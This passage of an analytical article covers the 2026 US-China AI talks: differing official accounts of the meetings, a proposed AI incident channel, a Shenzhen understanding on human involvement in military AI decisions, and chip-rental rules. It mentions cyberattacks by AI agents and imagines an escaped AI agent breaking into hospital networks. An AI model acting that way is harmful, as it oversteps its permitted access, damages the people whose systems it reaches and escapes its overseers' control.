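China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), from the Chinese-language broadcaster Phoenix Television, reports that Xie called for peaceful coexistence and more cooperation in trade, technology and culture. Its summary of his remarks contains nothing specific about AI risks. Phoenix also put "Super Intelligence" in quotation marks when reporting Bessent's plans, as is usual for someone else's term.

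### The Shenzhen meeting and the chip rules

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Global Times (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC, saying the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The two governments' accounts of their 2026 meetings differed in this way several times.

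| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, 13–15 May** | The main announcement stresses trade; Bessent mentions AI talks separately | The two leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI |
| **New York, 20 September** | The United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security | The trade teams also discussed AI, for the first time in that setting |
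| **Washington, 24–26 September** | A Super Intelligence Dialogue and an incident channel; both leaders adopt the new name | An AI dialogue and an incident mechanism, as a step towards fairer global governance |
| **Shenzhen, 19 November** | Humans must be involved in military decisions | The two countries should keep AI under human control; no mention of military limits |

The military agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry named no limits on weapons, and asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at the start. Bessent's two sentences set different standards. One requires human involvement in "any" military decision, and the other in "major" actions. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming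 missiles, because a person would react too slowly. The first standard might forbid these guns, but the second probably would not.

Human involvement can also become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He thought that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. American forces have similar incentives. Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

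Bessent denied any conflict between the agreement and the race. He said that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He overlooked the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents that had led Dario Amodei to call for a slowdown two months earlier.

Trump sounded more open to rules than he had in September. *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026), reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He also said he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. In Shenzhen, he promised to oppose "globalist" regulation. He seems to object more to international institutions than to an understanding with a rival.

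The Commerce Department had issued its rule restricting the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies three days before the meeting, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent, who was in charge of the AI dialogue, was also partly responsible for the rule because his Treasury Department had helped direct and write it. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced.

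The meeting still took place. This suggests that each government now treats the other's restrictions as a normal part of the relationship, much as Moscow and Washington negotiated over some missiles while building others. The talks may also have required too little of either side to be worth cancelling.

### What an incident channel can do without trust

Xiao Qian feared that Chinese officials might mistake an accident with an American AI agent for an attack. A warning could make that less likely. If such an agent broke into Chinese hospital computers, the United States could tell China that the agent was out of control, which network addresses it was using and how to block it. Avoiding retaliation would be reason enough to send the warning. Chinese engineers could check it by comparing the technical details with activity on their own networks.

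Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have likened the channel to the telephone hotline of the Cold War. The hotline between Washington and Moscow in fact carried written messages. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the 1967 war in the Middle East, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that aircraft leaving American carriers were going to investigate. Soviet ships were following the American fleet and could partly check this. The message was useful because it explained flights that the Soviet Union could already see and might have misread.

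A communication channel between governments cannot stop them from lying. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could report it as an accident, and after one such deception, others might not believe its next honest warning. A government might also keep quiet about a real accident to avoid revealing a secret system or embarrassing an important company. Or the other side may not answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

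The two governments have left most of the practical questions open. Berkowitz and Stan both note that the White House did not define "incident". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The definition of an incident matters most. Counting every AI-assisted hacking attempt will give officials too many alerts to read, but counting only proven threats to national security may delay the warning until after the damage, since nobody can tell in the first hours how far an escaped agent will spread.

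Governments also need to learn of incidents before they can report them, and most incidents will begin inside private companies. California's SB 53 usually gives large developers 15 days to report a serious incident, but a warning meant to prevent retaliation would have to reach Beijing within hours.

If criminals in a third country alter a freely downloadable Chinese model and use it against an American bank, the Chinese government may know nothing about it and feel no duty to warn anyone. American officials might still hold China responsible, given Bessent's remarks on CNBC. The two governments could agree in advance that an alert is not an admission of guilt and that each will investigate misuse of its companies' models on request. Neither has announced anything like this.

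### Risk reduction or mostly words

Those who see real progress point to contacts between officials below the two presidents. Wang Zichen, also of the Center for China and Globalization, told CBS News that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms were an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The armed forces have resumed regular meetings, and people who already know one another are more likely to believe an unexpected message. Officials from both countries discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

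The same article also gives sceptics evidence that such talks move slowly. The two countries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises but had not finished it by November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. The AI agreements are vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

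Much of this disagreement comes from treating two risks as one. An AI accident could do great harm by itself, and it could also start a conflict if a government mistook it for an attack. A working channel would make a mistaken response less likely, even if both countries developed AI as fast as they could. It would do almost nothing to prevent the accident itself, because that depends on how carefully companies build and test their systems. The talks therefore deserve more credit than critics give them on the risk of war, but very little so far on the risk of losing control of AI.

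Abiri, the critic of the "Regulation Sacrifice", argued in the Chinese publication Caixin on 24 November that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would address accidents at their source. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a small step towards this, but it does not oblige anyone to use the methods or to hold back a model that fails. If the two countries agreed on a common requirement, each would want to know whether the other was enforcing it. This is easier to check for products on public sale, because foreign researchers can test them, but they cannot test a system that a company or an army keeps to itself.

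It is too early to judge the dialogue by its results. 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site, reported that the next round would take place on 27 November under the trade mechanism. No outcome was public by 5 December. An agreed definition of an incident, a named office on each side or a joint exercise would be evidence that the two sides were starting to put the dialogue into practice.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit, held at Trump's golf club near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reports that Trump confirmed Xi would attend. The other members may have little chance to discuss AI there. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and by July the American hosts had cut back the agenda and presented the summit as a setting for the two leaders' meeting, according to Patrick (2026), in *G20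 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. India, Brazil and Indonesia will also be represented in Miami. An escaped AI agent could reach their computers as easily as American or Chinese ones, but neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to warn them.
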